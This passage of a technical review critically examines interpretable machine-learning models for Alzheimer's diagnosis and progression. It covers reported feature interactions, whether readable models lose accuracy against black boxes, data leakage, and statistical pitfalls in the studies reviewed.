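Cai, Hu and colleagues (2023) named pairs of interacting features in *Explainable Machine Learning with Pairwise Interactions for Predicting Conversion*. They trained EBMs on 1,042 ADNI participants with MCI to predict who would progress to Alzheimer's dementia within one, two, three, four or five years. The 21 features included age, sex, education, copies of APOE e4, measurements of the hippocampus and nearby regions, and several cognitive scores.

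The paper describes pairs only for the three-year model, where many were among the most important terms. The pair of age and e4 ranked fifth and raised the predicted risk for people over 75 with two copies of e4. The pair ranked sixth combined early or late MCI at the start of the study with the CDR sum of boxes, which adds up the ratings for each area the CDR covers. It raised the predicted risk for people with late MCI and a sum above 5.

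The sixth-place pair provides little information about biology, because both of its features are judgments of how impaired the person already was. It also depends on very few people. Three quarters of the participants had a sum of 2 or less at the start, so sums above 5 were unusual. To balance the two outcomes, Cai and colleagues created artificial patients by interpolating between real ones. This can turn a few unusual people into many data points and make a chance pattern among them look well supported.

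Adding the pairs to the three-year model raised its AUC from 0.78 to 0.81 and its accuracy from 72% to 75%. The three-year outcome was available for 580 people, so a test set of one tenth would have had about 58 people, and the gain in accuracy would amount to about two more correct predictions. Even a statistically reliable improvement would not have shown which pairs helped.

This EBM had APOE and several temporal lobe measurements available, and its participants came from the same research cohort as Ronge and colleagues' did. It could have selected APOE with temporal lobe volume, but that is not one of the two pairs the group describes. This is only weak evidence against the earlier result, because the EBM predicted progression rather than diagnosis.

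### Metabolites that appear together

Studies define interactions differently. In *SMILE*, Sha, Cuperlovic-Culf and Hu (2021) studied 242 small molecules in the blood of 57 people with Alzheimer's, 58 with MCI and 57 controls. Their algorithm starts with random short programs, keeps the most accurate, and repeatedly combines and alters them. They ran it 1,000 times for each pair of groups and treated two molecules as interacting if they often appeared in the same final program.

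For Alzheimer's against controls, the top pair was arachidonic acid and N,N-dimethylglycine. One program with perfect test accuracy used only these two molecules. It added their concentrations and compared the sum with a constant, so its score contained no interaction. Molecules that appear in many programs will also appear together by chance. Arachidonic acid appeared in about 55% of the 1,000 programs and dimethylglycine in about 20%, so if the algorithm had chosen them independently, they would have appeared together in about 110.

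Sha and colleagues also describe a network of pairs for Alzheimer's against MCI, a comparison in which their programs did no better than guessing (AUC of about 0.5). The label may be a mistake, since a nearby sentence mentions MCI against controls. If the label is correct, the method ranked interactions in programs that had learned nothing useful.

### Interaction scores from a deep network

Shao, Ahmed and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Clinical Data Analysis by Explaining Interaction Effects between Covariates*, started from a black box. They choose a reference value for each feature, such as "no diabetes", and run the trained network four times for each patient, keeping all other features at the patient's own values:

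*interaction score* = [*f*(both) − *f*(first only) − *f*(second only) + *f*(neither)] / (*change in first* × *change in second*)

Here *f* is the log-odds, and "first only" means that the second feature is at its reference value. In the toy model with a small hippocampus and e4, the score is 2 − 0 − (−1) + (−2) = 1, which equals the extra term. Averaging over patients gives a score for the population. Unlike the ranking by Ronge and colleagues, this score has a sign and a size, which can be interpreted like those of a regression coefficient.

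They tested the method on 50,000 simulated people with 100 features and 20 planted interactions, whose coefficients they drew at random between −10 and 10. The scores had the right sign for all 20 pairs and almost the right order, but only the five strongest positive and five strongest negative interactions stood out. The other ten scored close to zero, like pairs with no interaction. Given how they drew the coefficients, some of those ten probably had coefficients around 4 or 5 in size, which for two yes-or-no features would multiply the odds by 50 or more. These interactions scored low because the network had not learned them well enough. The scoring formula recovered the true coefficients when the group applied it directly to a known equation.

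The real data came from 500,000 US veterans aged 65 or over, of whom 88,027 were diagnosed with dementia within ten years. The network used 29 variables from health records, with no scans or genetic data, and had an AUC of 0.740. Of its 395 possible pairs, Shao and colleagues list the 24 that involve race. The largest scores were 0.69 for race and age and −0.53 for race and body mass index. The score for race and age means that the odds of dementia rise from the youngest to the oldest age in the model by a factor about twice as large for Black veterans as for white veterans.

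Both results agree in direction with earlier population studies that the group cites. A second method, which fits a simple model with product terms to the network's outputs, gave 0.41 and −0.68. Most studies in this area offer weaker checks than these. Still, 0.69 is far smaller than the interactions the network missed in the simulation. The real data had ten times as many people and fewer features, which should help, but the simulation does not show that a score of this size is reliable.

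The study's selection rule could also have created an interaction. Veterans without dementia were included only if they survived all ten years, a requirement that didn't apply to those with dementia. If death rates rose with age at different speeds in Black and white veterans, the comparison group would also have shrunk at different speeds, and the network would have learned a difference in survival as a difference in dementia risk. The researchers acknowledge that the rule excluded many of the oldest patients and plan to repeat the analysis with shorter follow-up.

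The smaller interaction scores are less trustworthy. Only 345 veterans had a traumatic brain injury on record. If Black veterans had these injuries at the average rate, the score of 0.09 for race and brain injury depends on about 30 Black veterans with such an injury. Shao and colleagues give no confidence intervals, and they warn that another network trained on the same data would produce different scores.

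### Gene pairs and virtual knock-outs

In *ADInteractome*, Wu, Maurya and colleagues (2026) looked for interactions between genes inside single brain cells. They used a Seattle atlas of gene activity in individual cell nuclei. They chose 42 donors whose brains had severe Alzheimer's changes and 9 with none, and gave every nucleus its donor's label. For 18 types of neuron, they trained a transformer to predict the label, then ranked pairs of genes by its attention weights.

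In four of the five cell types examined closely, the top pairs centred on *DLG2*, a gene for a protein that organises receptors at the junctions between neurons. Its partners included the receptor genes *GRIN1* and *GRIA3*. Several of these partnerships also appear in molecular databases, which is good evidence that the proteins work together, but they can do so in healthy brains as well as diseased ones.

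Wu and colleagues then ran a virtual experiment. They hid nearly all genes from the trained network, which lowered its accuracy, and measured how much accuracy returned when they restored one pair. In one cell type, restoring *DLG2* and *GRIA3* raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while restoring *DLG2* and *GRIA2* lowered it by 2.3 points. On average, the chosen pairs did better than random pairs in all four cell types, and the difference was significant in two.

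The experiment shows that the network can use these genes, but it doesn't isolate an interaction. *GRIA3* might have recovered all 3.4 points without *DLG2*. Testing for an interaction would also require restoring each gene alone and subtracting the separate effects from the joint effect, as in the formula for interaction scores. The effects were also small in absolute terms. In another cell type, every change in accuracy is a multiple of 1/266, which suggests a test on 266 nuclei. If so, the median recovery of 1.1 points means that three more nuclei were classified correctly.

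The group points out that the same network both chose and judged the pairs, and calls the experiment a sanity check. The small number of donors is another difficulty, because nuclei from one person share that person's sex, genes and tissue handling. Thousands of nuclei from nine unaffected donors still represent only nine people, while the 36,601 genes in the data form about 670 million pairs.

### Reading attention as interaction

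Attention weights are tempting to read as interactions because they come in pairs. In a transformer, each feature *i* has a set of weights *A*ᵢⱼ over all the features, which sum to 1, and the layer's output for that feature is

*output*ᵢ = Σ *A*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ

where *v*ⱼ is a vector computed from feature *j*. A large *A*ᵢⱼ means that feature *j* contributes heavily to the output for feature *i*.

Two features can have a large attention weight between them without interacting. Suppose the attention weight from the first feature to the second is 0.9 in every patient. The output is 0.1*v*₁ + 0.9*v*₂, and in the first layer *v*₁ depends only on the first feature and *v*₂ only on the second, so the output is a sum of separate effects, as in an additive model. An interaction arises if the weights change with the patient's values, or if later layers combine the features nonlinearly. A small weight that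 changes a lot can therefore matter more than a large one that never changes. In later layers, the vectors already contain a mixture of features, so a weight no longer belongs to a single pair.

Wu and colleagues accept much of this. They note that attention also depends on how commonly a gene is active and on how a fixed total of attention is divided among genes, and they use it only to rank hypotheses. In *FUSION-AD*, Iqbal, Arif and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on clinical records and interpret attention more directly, taking higher scores as stronger links between features.

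The reported numerical results don't support a claim that any particular pair of features interacts. Each feature has a single attention weight, and the highest are for functional assessment (0.213), memory complaints (0.207) and the MMSE (0.139), all closely related to the diagnosis. The ranking correlated fairly well with SHAP's (0.71), but both rankings cover only single features.

The 2,149 records were also synthetic, so any interaction in them would reflect the program that generated them rather than patients. Iqbal and colleagues say the system needs testing on real data. Some of their other results are inconsistent. For each of several conditions, they report the rate of Alzheimer's among people with the condition and the ratio of that rate to the rate in the whole data set. Dividing the rate by the ratio should always give the same overall rate, but it gives 28% for high cholesterol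 and 51% for obesity.

### The findings side by side

| Study | Data | Leading interactions | Check on them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ronge and colleagues | 1,492 people, ADNI | APOE with temporal or frontal lobe volume | Comparison with known anatomy |
| Das and colleagues | 151 people, ADNI | None singled out | None |
| Cai and colleagues | 1,042 people, ADNI | Age with e4; stage of MCI with CDR | Accuracy with and without pairs |
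| Sha and colleagues | 172 people | Arachidonic acid with dimethylglycine | None for the interaction |
| Shao and colleagues | 500,000 veterans | Race with age; race with body mass index | Simulation; earlier studies |
| Wu and colleagues | 51 brain donors | *DLG2* with receptor genes | Virtual knock-out; databases |
| Iqbal and colleagues | 2,149 synthetic records | No pair with a number | Comparison with SHAP |

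No pair appears twice in the table, but most of these studies could not have found each other's pairs because their data differed. The veterans' records had no genetic data or scans, and two of the studies used only molecules in blood. The table also cannot show whether built-in or post-hoc methods find more real interactions, because studies using one kind of method rarely gave their models the same features as studies using the other. Some volunteers may be in all three ADNI studies, so these don't count as three independent cohorts.

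### What larger studies find about APOE

APOE has the most outside evidence of any feature, and its best-supported interaction is with ancestry. In data on 68,756 people, *APOE Genotype and Alzheimer Disease Risk Across Age, Sex, and Population Ancestry* found that the e4 variant raised the risk of Alzheimer's most in East Asian people, followed by non-Hispanic white, non-Hispanic Black and Hispanic people. An autopsy study, *Sex Differences in Amyloid Pathology by Race, Ancestry, and Apolipoprotein E ε4*, likewise found that e4 had a weaker effect on amyloid plaques in people with more African ancestry. This interaction was not reported for any of the models in the table.

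The study of 68,756 people also treats it as established that age modifies the effect of e4, which makes the EBM's interaction between age and e4 plausible. The study does not confirm the details of that interaction, because the EBM's participants already had MCI, and age and e4 could interact differently in how fast MCI progresses than in who becomes ill.

The evidence on sex is mixed, and depends on the outcome:

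- **Diagnosis.** *Impact of sex, ancestry, and local ancestry on Apolipoprotein E (APOE)* pooled 50 data sets with 30,539 people and found no significant difference in risk between men and women with the same e4 genotype.
- **Amyloid.** *Sex Differences in Apolipoprotein E and Alzheimer Disease Pathology Across Ancestries* found that e4 lowered amyloid in spinal fluid more in European men (by 0.63) than in European women (by 0.52). The autopsy study found a significant but modest interaction. On PET scans, *Sex Differences in Alzheimer Disease Imaging Biomarkers in a Diverse, Community-Based Cohort* found none.
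- **Tau.** The same PET study found larger sex differences in e4 carriers in three groups of brain regions, two of which remained significant after a correction for multiple tests.

The results listed here conflict on whether APOE interacts with sex, so a model that reported this interaction could be supported or contradicted depending on which result was cited. None of these studies tested for an interaction between APOE and temporal lobe volume, so the factorization machine's leading result remains unconfirmed.

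### Thousands of pairs and about a thousand people

If none of the 5,886 pairs in the factorization machine truly interacted, testing each at the usual 5% level would still produce about 294 significant results by chance. The ten strongest would typically all have p-values below 0.0017, so a published top ten could look convincing even if none of its interactions were real. The problem is smaller for an EBM with 21 features, whose 210 pairs would produce about 10 or 11 significant results by chance.

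Real interactions would be hard to pick out from the false positives. Suppose 20 of the 5,886 pairs were real and the study had an even chance of detecting each. At a 5% threshold, it would find 10 of them along with about 293 false ones, so only one in 30 significant pairs would be real. Dividing the threshold by the number of tests lowers it to 0.0000085 and removes the false ones, but a study then needs about five times as many people to keep an even chance of detecting a given interaction.

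Detecting interactions also takes more people than detecting main effects. With two yes-or-no features that split a cohort evenly, an interaction estimate has twice the standard error of a main effect estimate, because it compares four groups rather than two halves. In the spinal-fluid study, the effect of e4 differed between the sexes by about a fifth of its overall size. Detecting an interaction of that relative size takes about 100 times as many people as detecting the main effect. A cohort of 1,492 is therefore ample for showing that APOE matters, but far too small for most questions about what modifies its effect.

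In a factorization machine, every pair that includes APOE uses the same APOE vector. If training happens to make that vector too long, the interaction weights for all 108 APOE pairs grow in magnitude together. Several APOE pairs in a top ten may therefore result from that one chance error, rather than being separate findings that support each other.

Testing the selected interactions again in the same data does not help, because selecting features and testing them on the same people biases the p-values (*An Efficient Post-Selection Inference on High-Order Interaction Models*, 2015). A valid test has to compare the result only with other data sets in which the same pair would have been selected. The method in that paper can do this for combinations of up to five out of 5,000 features, more than 10¹⁶ in all. SHIMR's first author, Das, with Duy and colleagues, later developed faster tests for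 models made of such rules in *Fast and More Powerful Selective Inference for Sparse High-order Interaction Model* (2021), which describes the bias as "cherry-picking". The Alzheimer's studies in the table did not use tests of this kind.

### What would settle the matter

Simulated data could show how often each method reports interactions that don't exist. Researchers could fit an additive model to ADNI and use its probabilities to draw an artificial diagnosis, Alzheimer's or normal, for every participant. The new data would keep the real correlations between biomarkers, which the simulations of Shao and colleagues lacked, but would contain no interactions in the log-odds. Any pair that a method ranked highly would be a false positive, and a few hundred repetitions would show how strong these false interactions usually appear. The researchers could then add an interaction, such as an extra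 0.5 in the log-odds for e4 carriers with a small hippocampus, and count how often each method found it. Running the same test on a factorization machine, an EBM and a deep network with Shapley interaction values would allow a fair comparison of built-in and post-hoc explanations.

Before looking at data from real patients, researchers should name the pairs of variables they will test, the scale and the expected direction. With three pairs, such as e4 with age, sex and temporal lobe volume, the significance threshold would be 0.017 instead of 0.0000085. *Tau-PET and CSF MTBR-tau243 comparisons validate increased tau aggregation in females* shows that a narrow question can be informative. Its central analysis tested whether sex changes the relationship between one form of tau in spinal fluid and tau on PET scans. In cohorts of 446 and 219 people, the interactions were 0.04 and 0.009, much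 smaller than the main effects of 1.1 and 0.7.

A second cohort matters because even careful results can fail to replicate. In *Elevated temporal tau PET predicts faster cognitive decline in women than men*, tau predicted steeper decline in women than in men in the A4/LEARN cohort, but the difference was not significant in the HABS cohort. In a third cohort, the difference was no longer significant after adjusting for amyloid. Main effects replicate more reliably, but they can also fail to. *Global and regional amyloid-β in explaining APOE-ε4 and sex associations* found that e4 carriers and women had more tau in the inner temporal lobe in both of its autopsy cohorts, but that women had significantly more amyloid there in only one.

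A non-significant result in a small cohort doesn't prove that an interaction is absent, so a replication should compare the sizes of the estimates and their confidence intervals. Both estimates should use the same reference population, because an interaction's size can change when the biomarkers are correlated differently. The replication could use a simpler model than a deep network. For APOE and temporal lobe volume, a logistic regression with a nonlinear term for volume, a main effect for e4 and one interaction term would be enough.

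## What interpretability costs or gains in accuracy

Most of the interactions reported in Alzheimer's data are small, unconfirmed or both, so a model that leaves them out may lose very little accuracy. Researchers still disagree about whether interpretable models are less accurate. Kang, Li and colleagues (2023) wrote in *An Interpretable Machine Learning Model with Deep Learning-based Imaging Biomarkers* that they often are, because they cannot fully use data as detailed as a brain scan. Rudin calls the trade-off between interpretability and accuracy a myth, particularly for data with meaningful features. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, since Kang, Li and colleagues are writing mainly about images and Rudin mainly about tables.

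*General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) cites older work by Hand, who found that simple models often achieved more than 90% of the predictive power of complex ones on tabular data. That is a good reason to try a simple model first, but the remaining predictive power could matter a lot in a memory clinic.

### Many models that fit equally well

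Formally, Rudin's Rashomon set contains every model *f* whose error is within a small margin *ε* of the lowest error any model achieves:

*error*(*f*) ≤ *lowest error* + *ε*

When labels are noisy, more models tend to score close to the best one, which makes it more likely that at least one of them is interpretable. Suppose clinicians mislabel 15% of people at random. A model that detects the disease perfectly would agree with the labels 85% of the time, and a model that misdiagnoses 5% of people would agree with them 81.5% of the time. The measured gap is 3.5 points while the real gap is 5, so the second model looks closer to the best one than it is.

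A model can also leave out an interaction with little or no loss of accuracy. In the earlier toy model, the log-odds of dementia were −2 for a patient with neither sign, −1 with e4 only, 0 with a small hippocampus only and 2 with both. If the four groups are equally common, the closest additive model gives them −2.25, −0.75, 0.25 and 1.75. The groups stay in the same order, so the AUC does not change. The predicted probability of dementia for a patient with both signs falls only from 88% to 85%.

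An additive model fails when an interaction reverses the direction of a marker's effect. If a marker indicated dementia in e4 carriers and good health in everyone else, and all four combinations of marker and carrier status were equally common, an additive model would have an AUC of 0.5. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) likewise reports that additive models lose accuracy where high-order interactions dominate, but remain competitive with neural networks on tabular data, especially small datasets. APOE's best-supported interaction, with ancestry, is harmless to an additive model because it changes how much e4 raises the risk, not whether it does.

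Models with similar accuracy can produce different explanations for the same diagnosis, even if they are all additive. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) points out that the curves of such additive models can be very different.

### GL-ICNN: changing only the output

Kang and colleagues came closest to a controlled comparison on brain scans. They compared GL-ICNN, which attaches an EBM to a set of convolutional networks, with GL-CNN, a black box with the same convolutional design but an ordinary neural network at the end.

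Both models start from a map of the grey matter, which software calculates from an MRI scan. They divide it into patches that cover the whole brain without overlapping. One large network processes the whole map and a smaller network processes each patch. In GL-ICNN, averaging reduces each network's output to one number, and the EBM adds up a curve for each:

*log-odds* = *b* + *f*₀(*whole brain*) + *f*₁(*patch 1*) + *f*₂(*patch 2*) + …

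This EBM has no terms for pairs. The final layers of GL-CNN, by contrast, can combine the patches in any way.

Training the two parts of GL-ICNN together is awkward. Neural networks learn by backpropagation, which needs to know how a small change in each number would affect the error. An EBM's staircase curves are flat between jumps, so a small change usually has no effect. Kang and colleagues therefore alternate between the two parts:

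1. Train GL-CNN for a few rounds, then replace its final layers with an EBM.
2. Keep the convolutional networks fixed and fit the EBM to their outputs.
3. Keep the EBM fixed and adjust the convolutional networks.
4. Measure the error on a validation set, save the model if the error fell, and return to step 2. Stop after the error has failed to fall for a set number of rounds.

The printed algorithm doesn't specify how step 3 gets a useful signal through the flat parts of the trees. It also compares each round's error only with the previous round's, so with errors of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.35, it would save the third model instead of the better first one. This may be a slip in the notation.

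On ADNI, GL-ICNN had an AUC of 0.956 for distinguishing dementia from normal cognition. An EBM that used only regional grey-matter volumes scored 0.904 (p = 0.04), and the same convolutional design with a linear output layer scored 0.883 (p = 0.01). For predicting which people with MCI would develop dementia within three years, GL-ICNN's AUC was 0.694, not significantly different from any other model's. GL-ICNN's performance also did not differ significantly from that of GL-CNN or two other black boxes on either task, in ADNI or in a separate Dutch cohort.

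The linear version's low score is strange, because a convolutional network that can produce a number for a patch could also learn to apply the EBM's curve to that number. A plain sum of such outputs could therefore, in principle, represent almost anything GL-ICNN can. The gap of 0.073 probably comes from how well the training worked, or from chance. Either could also explain the difference between GL-ICNN and GL-CNN, since GL-ICNN starts as a partly trained GL-CNN and is then trained differently.

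### What the sum leaves opaque

A doctor can see how much the patch around the left hippocampus added to a patient's score. But a convolutional network produced that number, which has no unit. It could reflect shrinkage, the shape of the tissue or an error in the grey-matter map. PANIC's comparison of PET scans with prototypes had the same weakness.

The whole-brain network is a bigger problem because its single number can include interactions between brain regions. For example, the network could learn that a small hippocampus matters more when the temporal lobe has also shrunk. The EBM would still add the number to the score as if it were a main effect, so the model can contain interactions even though its formula has no interaction terms. The whole-brain number can also repeat or cancel the contribution of any patch, much as the deep network could in the combined model of Ronge and colleagues.

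GL-ICNN is therefore only partly interpretable, and its accuracy does not show how accurate a fully readable model of a scan would be. Removing the whole-brain network would give a better estimate, because the sum would then at least rule out interactions between patches, though each patch would still need a network to score it.

### How much 86 people can show

Kang and colleagues used a tenth of the participants for testing. For diagnosis, that is about 34 people with dementia and 52 controls. A common approximation for the variance of an AUC of *A*, with *m* patients and *n* controls, is

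[ *A*(1 − *A*) + (*m* − 1)(*A*/(2 − *A*) − *A*²) + (*n* − 1)(2*A*²/(1 + *A*) − *A*²) ] / *mn*

For GL-ICNN's 0.956, this gives a variance of 0.00065. The standard error is the square root of the variance, about 0.025, so the 95% confidence interval, about two standard errors either way, is 0.91 to 1.00. For MCI, with about 23 people who progressed and 63 who did not, the interval runs from 0.56, which is barely better than guessing, to 0.83.

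Comparing two models on the same people is more precise than comparing them on different people, because a patient who is hard for one model is usually hard for the other. The difference between GL-ICNN and the EBM on volumes was 0.052, with a published p-value of 0.04. That p-value corresponds to about 2.05 standard errors, so the standard error was about 0.025 and the 95% interval ran from roughly 0.00 to 0.10.

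The comparison with the black boxes was probably about as precise. Even if GL-ICNN and GL-CNN had scored the same, the data would have been compatible with a true difference of 0.05 in either direction, which is as large as the advantage over plain volumes that the study counts as a real improvement. For MCI, the margin would be around 0.13. "Not significantly different" therefore means that the study did not detect a loss of accuracy from interpretability, and it could easily have missed one large enough to matter.

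The significant results are not very secure either. With six competing models and four tasks, there were up to 24 comparisons, and about one of them would be expected to have a p-value below 0.05 by chance.

### A linear model on the same cohorts

Kang's group published a larger study in 2026. BIGR's *New Paper! An interpretable machine learning framework with data-informed imaging biomarkers* (2026), a note from the group's lab, identifies the study's model as Glo&Loc-EBM, the older framework that GL-ICNN was meant to simplify. In the 2023 version, the researchers trained a network on whole scans, hid one block of the scan at a time, and chose the ten regions where this changed the output most. They trained a small network on each region, then gave all 11 predicted probabilities to an EBM with two pair terms. They had therefore used a post-hoc method to choose the features of an interpretable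 model. Training took 81.3 hours, compared with 7.8 for GL-ICNN.

In the 2023 paper, the EBM had a higher AUC (0.970) than the whole-brain network alone (0.944). But the EBM combined 11 networks, which often improves predictions whether or not the result is interpretable. Across ten random splits of the data, the interval for the single network was 0.870 to 1.00, which includes the EBM's score.

An earlier paper from the same research group, *Cross-Cohort Generalizability of Deep and Conventional Machine Learning for MRI-based Diagnosis* (Bron, Klein and colleagues, 2020), compared a convolutional network with a linear SVM on the same two cohorts. The SVM has one fixed weight per voxel, and both models used the same grey-matter maps. The table combines their AUCs with those of the later models, including the results from *An interpretable machine learning framework with data-informed imaging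 biomarkers* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026).

| Model | Dementia, ADNI | MCI, ADNI | Dementia, Dutch cohort | MCI, Dutch cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear SVM | 0.940 | 0.756 | 0.896 | 0.665 |
| Convolutional network | 0.933 | 0.742 | 0.876 | 0.702 |
| GL-ICNN | 0.956 | 0.694 | not stated as a number | not stated as a number |
| Glo&Loc-EBM, 2026 | 0.969 | 0.750 | 0.871 | 0.666 |

The studies tested on different subsets of ADNI, so small differences within a column mean little. The Dutch cohort comes from university memory clinics. The people in its comparison group had noticed a decline in their thinking but did not have MCI, which makes the diagnosis harder.

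None of the newer designs clearly beats the linear SVM. The SVM has hundreds of thousands of weights, too many to check one by one, but it has no interactions and its weights can be displayed as a map. In the Dutch cohort, only 48 people with MCI progressed and 91 did not, so the interval for Glo&Loc-EBM's 0.666 is about 0.57 to 0.76. All the models in that column could be equally good.

When Bron and colleagues tested both methods on minimally processed scans instead of grey-matter maps, the SVM's AUC for diagnosis fell from 0.940 to 0.801, while the network's fell only from 0.933 to 0.898. The linear SVM gives each voxel a fixed weight, which works well only if that voxel shows the same piece of anatomy in every patient. This is nearly true of grey-matter maps because software has already aligned the brains and measured the tissue. With minimally processed scans, the network has to learn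 to do some of this work itself, which a linear model cannot do.

How much accuracy a readable model loses on scans therefore depends on how much processing is done beforehand. The result on grey-matter maps does not hold in every study. In the heatmap study by Wang and colleagues, the network was six points more accurate than a linear SVM. For MCI, one scan may contain little more information about the next three years than current methods already extract, so a complex model may have little to gain. Bron and colleagues cite a review in which the AUC of current methods approached about 0.75 as studies got larger.

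### Folds, tuning and repeated scans

Studies often average results over several folds to make better use of a small cohort. These results are not independent, though, because the training sets overlap. With five folds, any two training sets share three quarters of their people, so a model that benefits by chance from one is likely to benefit from the next. *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning* warns that ignoring this dependence produces too many false positives when researchers compare models.

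Suppose a black box beats a readable model by 3, 1, 4, 0 and 2 percentage points on five folds. The mean is 2 points and the standard deviation is 1.58. An ordinary *t*-test divides the variance by five, which gives a standard error of 0.71 and a p-value of 0.047. A common correction adds the ratio of test people to training people:

*variance of the mean* = *variance between folds* × (1/5 + 1/4)

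With this correction, the standard error rises to 1.06 and the p-value to 0.13, so the same five results are no longer significant. Bron and colleagues used it for their 20 random splits. PANIC's small lead over DAFT also came from five folds, so it needs the same caution.

Tuning can distort a comparison just as much, because researchers usually know their own model best and try more settings for it than for its competitors. Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026) warn in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* that comparisons published to introduce a new model can unintentionally favour it. In *TabArena* (2025), a continuously updated benchmark for tabular data, rankings also depended on how researchers validated models and whether they combined several tuned versions of a model.

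Choosing a network's settings by their scores on the test set inflates the reported AUC. If 20 settings all had a true AUC of 0.956, the best of them on GL-ICNN's 86 test people would score roughly 0.03 above their average by luck, assuming a correlation of 0.5 between their errors.

A deep network's apparent accuracy advantage can disappear when it is compared with a good baseline. Bravo-Ortíz, Holguin-Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers and capsule networks vs classical ML on clinical data*, reported 90.58% accuracy in a three-class task for a hybrid deep network on ADNI's clinical data, but well-tuned boosted decision trees did about as well. However, the study provides little evidence about how interpretability affects accuracy, because its inputs included CDR ratings and delayed story recall, which are also used to make the diagnoses the models predict. This circularity can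 hide real differences between models.

The most damaging error is to put scans of one person in both the training and test sets. A network can then recognise the person's anatomy and repeat the diagnosis it saw in training. *Convolutional Neural Networks for Classification of Alzheimer's Disease* (2019) lists several ways this happens, including splitting visits or image slices at random and creating altered copies of scans before splitting the data. *Don't Push the Button!* (2024) describes a study with about 1,200 scans of 340 ADNI participants, in which accuracy dropped by about 8% once the researchers split the data by person.

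*Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies. The 27 that clearly used different people for training and testing had accuracies of 66 to 90%, while those at high risk of data leakage reported 95 to 99%. In one study that tried both methods, accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when different people were used for testing. The share of studies at high risk fell from 66.7% in 2016–2019 to 9.5% in 2022–2023. But *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* found that studies using slices or patches still seldom report whether they trained and tested on different people.

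This error probably favours black boxes, because a flexible network can memorise the pattern of brain folds that identifies a person, while a curve for hippocampal volume cannot. Someone who compares a carefully tested EBM with a published accuracy of 98% may conclude that interpretability lowers accuracy by ten points or more, when much of the gap comes from how the data were split.

### Evidence from other tables

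Larger benchmarks avoid some of these problems by using many data sets. In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of additive model with seven common machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They tuned every model extensively, which took 68,500 runs, and found no strict trade-off between accuracy and interpretability. This is better evidence for Rudin's position than any single dementia study, although a black box may still be more accurate on a particular data set.

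Billa and colleagues tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 data sets but did not test black-box models. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) were among the best at predicting numbers. For classification, which includes diagnosis, no method was consistently best, and the best method could not be predicted from a data set's characteristics. A team that finds one interpretable model less accurate than a neural network has therefore not shown how much accuracy is lost by requiring interpretability, because another interpretable model might have done better. Trying several takes time, and methods that search for very compact models were much slower to train in the study.

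Their data sets were also tidier than Alzheimer's data. They used only two-way classification, removed columns with more than 30% of values missing, and then removed every row that still had a missing value. The 30% rule would have removed the spinal-fluid measurements from the data that Ronge and colleagues used, because those measurements were missing from 73% of visits.

How much accuracy a readable model loses also depends on how simple it has to be. The short rules in *LearnAD* lost some accuracy, while the additive curves of Noshin and colleagues lost almost none.

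### Tabular foundation models

TabPFN, a newer kind of black box, may raise the accuracy that interpretable models have to match. It is a transformer trained on a huge number of artificial tables. A researcher gives it a table of patients' measurements and known diagnoses, along with a new patient's measurements, and it predicts the new patient's diagnosis without further training. Because it has already learned the patterns that tables tend to contain, it should be most useful for small data sets, where simple models have traditionally done well.

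Researchers have begun to apply TabPFN to dementia. *Longitudinal Progression Prediction of Alzheimer's Disease with Tabular Foundation Model* (Ding, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses it to forecast the course of the disease from repeated visits. *TabPFN-3* (2026), the technical report on a later version, lists this among the model's medical uses. ScienceToStartup (2026) summarises a study in which TabPFN predicted three-year progression from MCI better than traditional methods when data were limited. Its inputs were demographic data, APOE, brain volumes, spinal-fluid markers and PET.

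The evidence is mixed outside dementia. According to *When trees still beat tabular foundation models*, the newest tabular foundation models won about 83% of comparisons in one benchmark. A win rate does not measure how much better a model is, since a model that was ahead by 0.001 every time would win 100%. The test data also came from the same source as the training data, so the benchmark did not show how the models would perform on patients at a new hospital. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (2026) compared TabPFN with 12 older methods on 12 clinical tasks, in cohorts of 788 to 139,528 patients, and reported that established methods performed as well as TabPFN.

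Language models adapted to tables are another competitor. In *Enabling Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis on Biomarker Data with Tabular LLMs* (2025), one such model distinguished Alzheimer's from normal cognition better than a tabular foundation model when both had only a few example patients. Kearney, Yang and colleagues extended this work to four ADNI data sets in *Tabular LLMs for Interpretable Few-Shot Alzheimer's Disease Prediction with Multimodal Biomedical Data* (2026), where they also note that deep learning often fails to beat classical methods on small tables.

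A team that wants a readable model can still use TabPFN to quickly estimate how much accuracy a table of data allows, a use of black boxes that Rudin accepts. If an EBM comes within 0.01 of TabPFN's AUC on several hundred test patients, the team has some reassurance that it is giving up little accuracy. If the gap is 0.05, the EBM may be missing an important interaction, and the team can look for one to add.

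### A fair test

A study designed to measure the difference in accuracy between a readable model and a black box would set the largest acceptable loss in advance, for example 0.02 in AUC. For diagnosis, it would need about 1,100 test participants to have an 80% chance of ruling out a larger loss, assuming that the two models are equally good and that the study has the same mix of patients and precision per person as GL-ICNN's. For predicting progression from MCI, it would need about 7,800. Allowing a loss of 0.05 would reduce this number to about 1,250, which several cohorts could supply together.

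Every model should get the same participants, the same inputs and the same number of tuning attempts. Researchers would run the comparison separately on brain volumes, grey-matter maps and minimally processed scans, leaving cognitive scores out of all three. On volumes, they could compare an EBM with and without pairs, a factorization machine and TabPFN. On scans, they could compare a linear model, GL-CNN, and GL-ICNN with and without its whole-brain network. For GL-ICNN, testing the model with and without that network matters most, because the network can hide interactions between regions and the test would measure how much accuracy the model gains from it.

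The TADPOLE challenge offers a way to test models on data that no team has seen. Teams trained models on existing ADNI data and submitted forecasts by November 2017 (Marinescu, 2020, *TADPOLE Challenge*). The organisers then waited for new data and scored the forecasts on later visits by 219 people. No submission was best at predicting all three outcomes: diagnosis, a cognitive score and the volume of the ventricles. A similar contest could require each team to submit both a readable model and a black box, so that the team's skill would affect both.

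## Whether the explanations are true to the model and the disease

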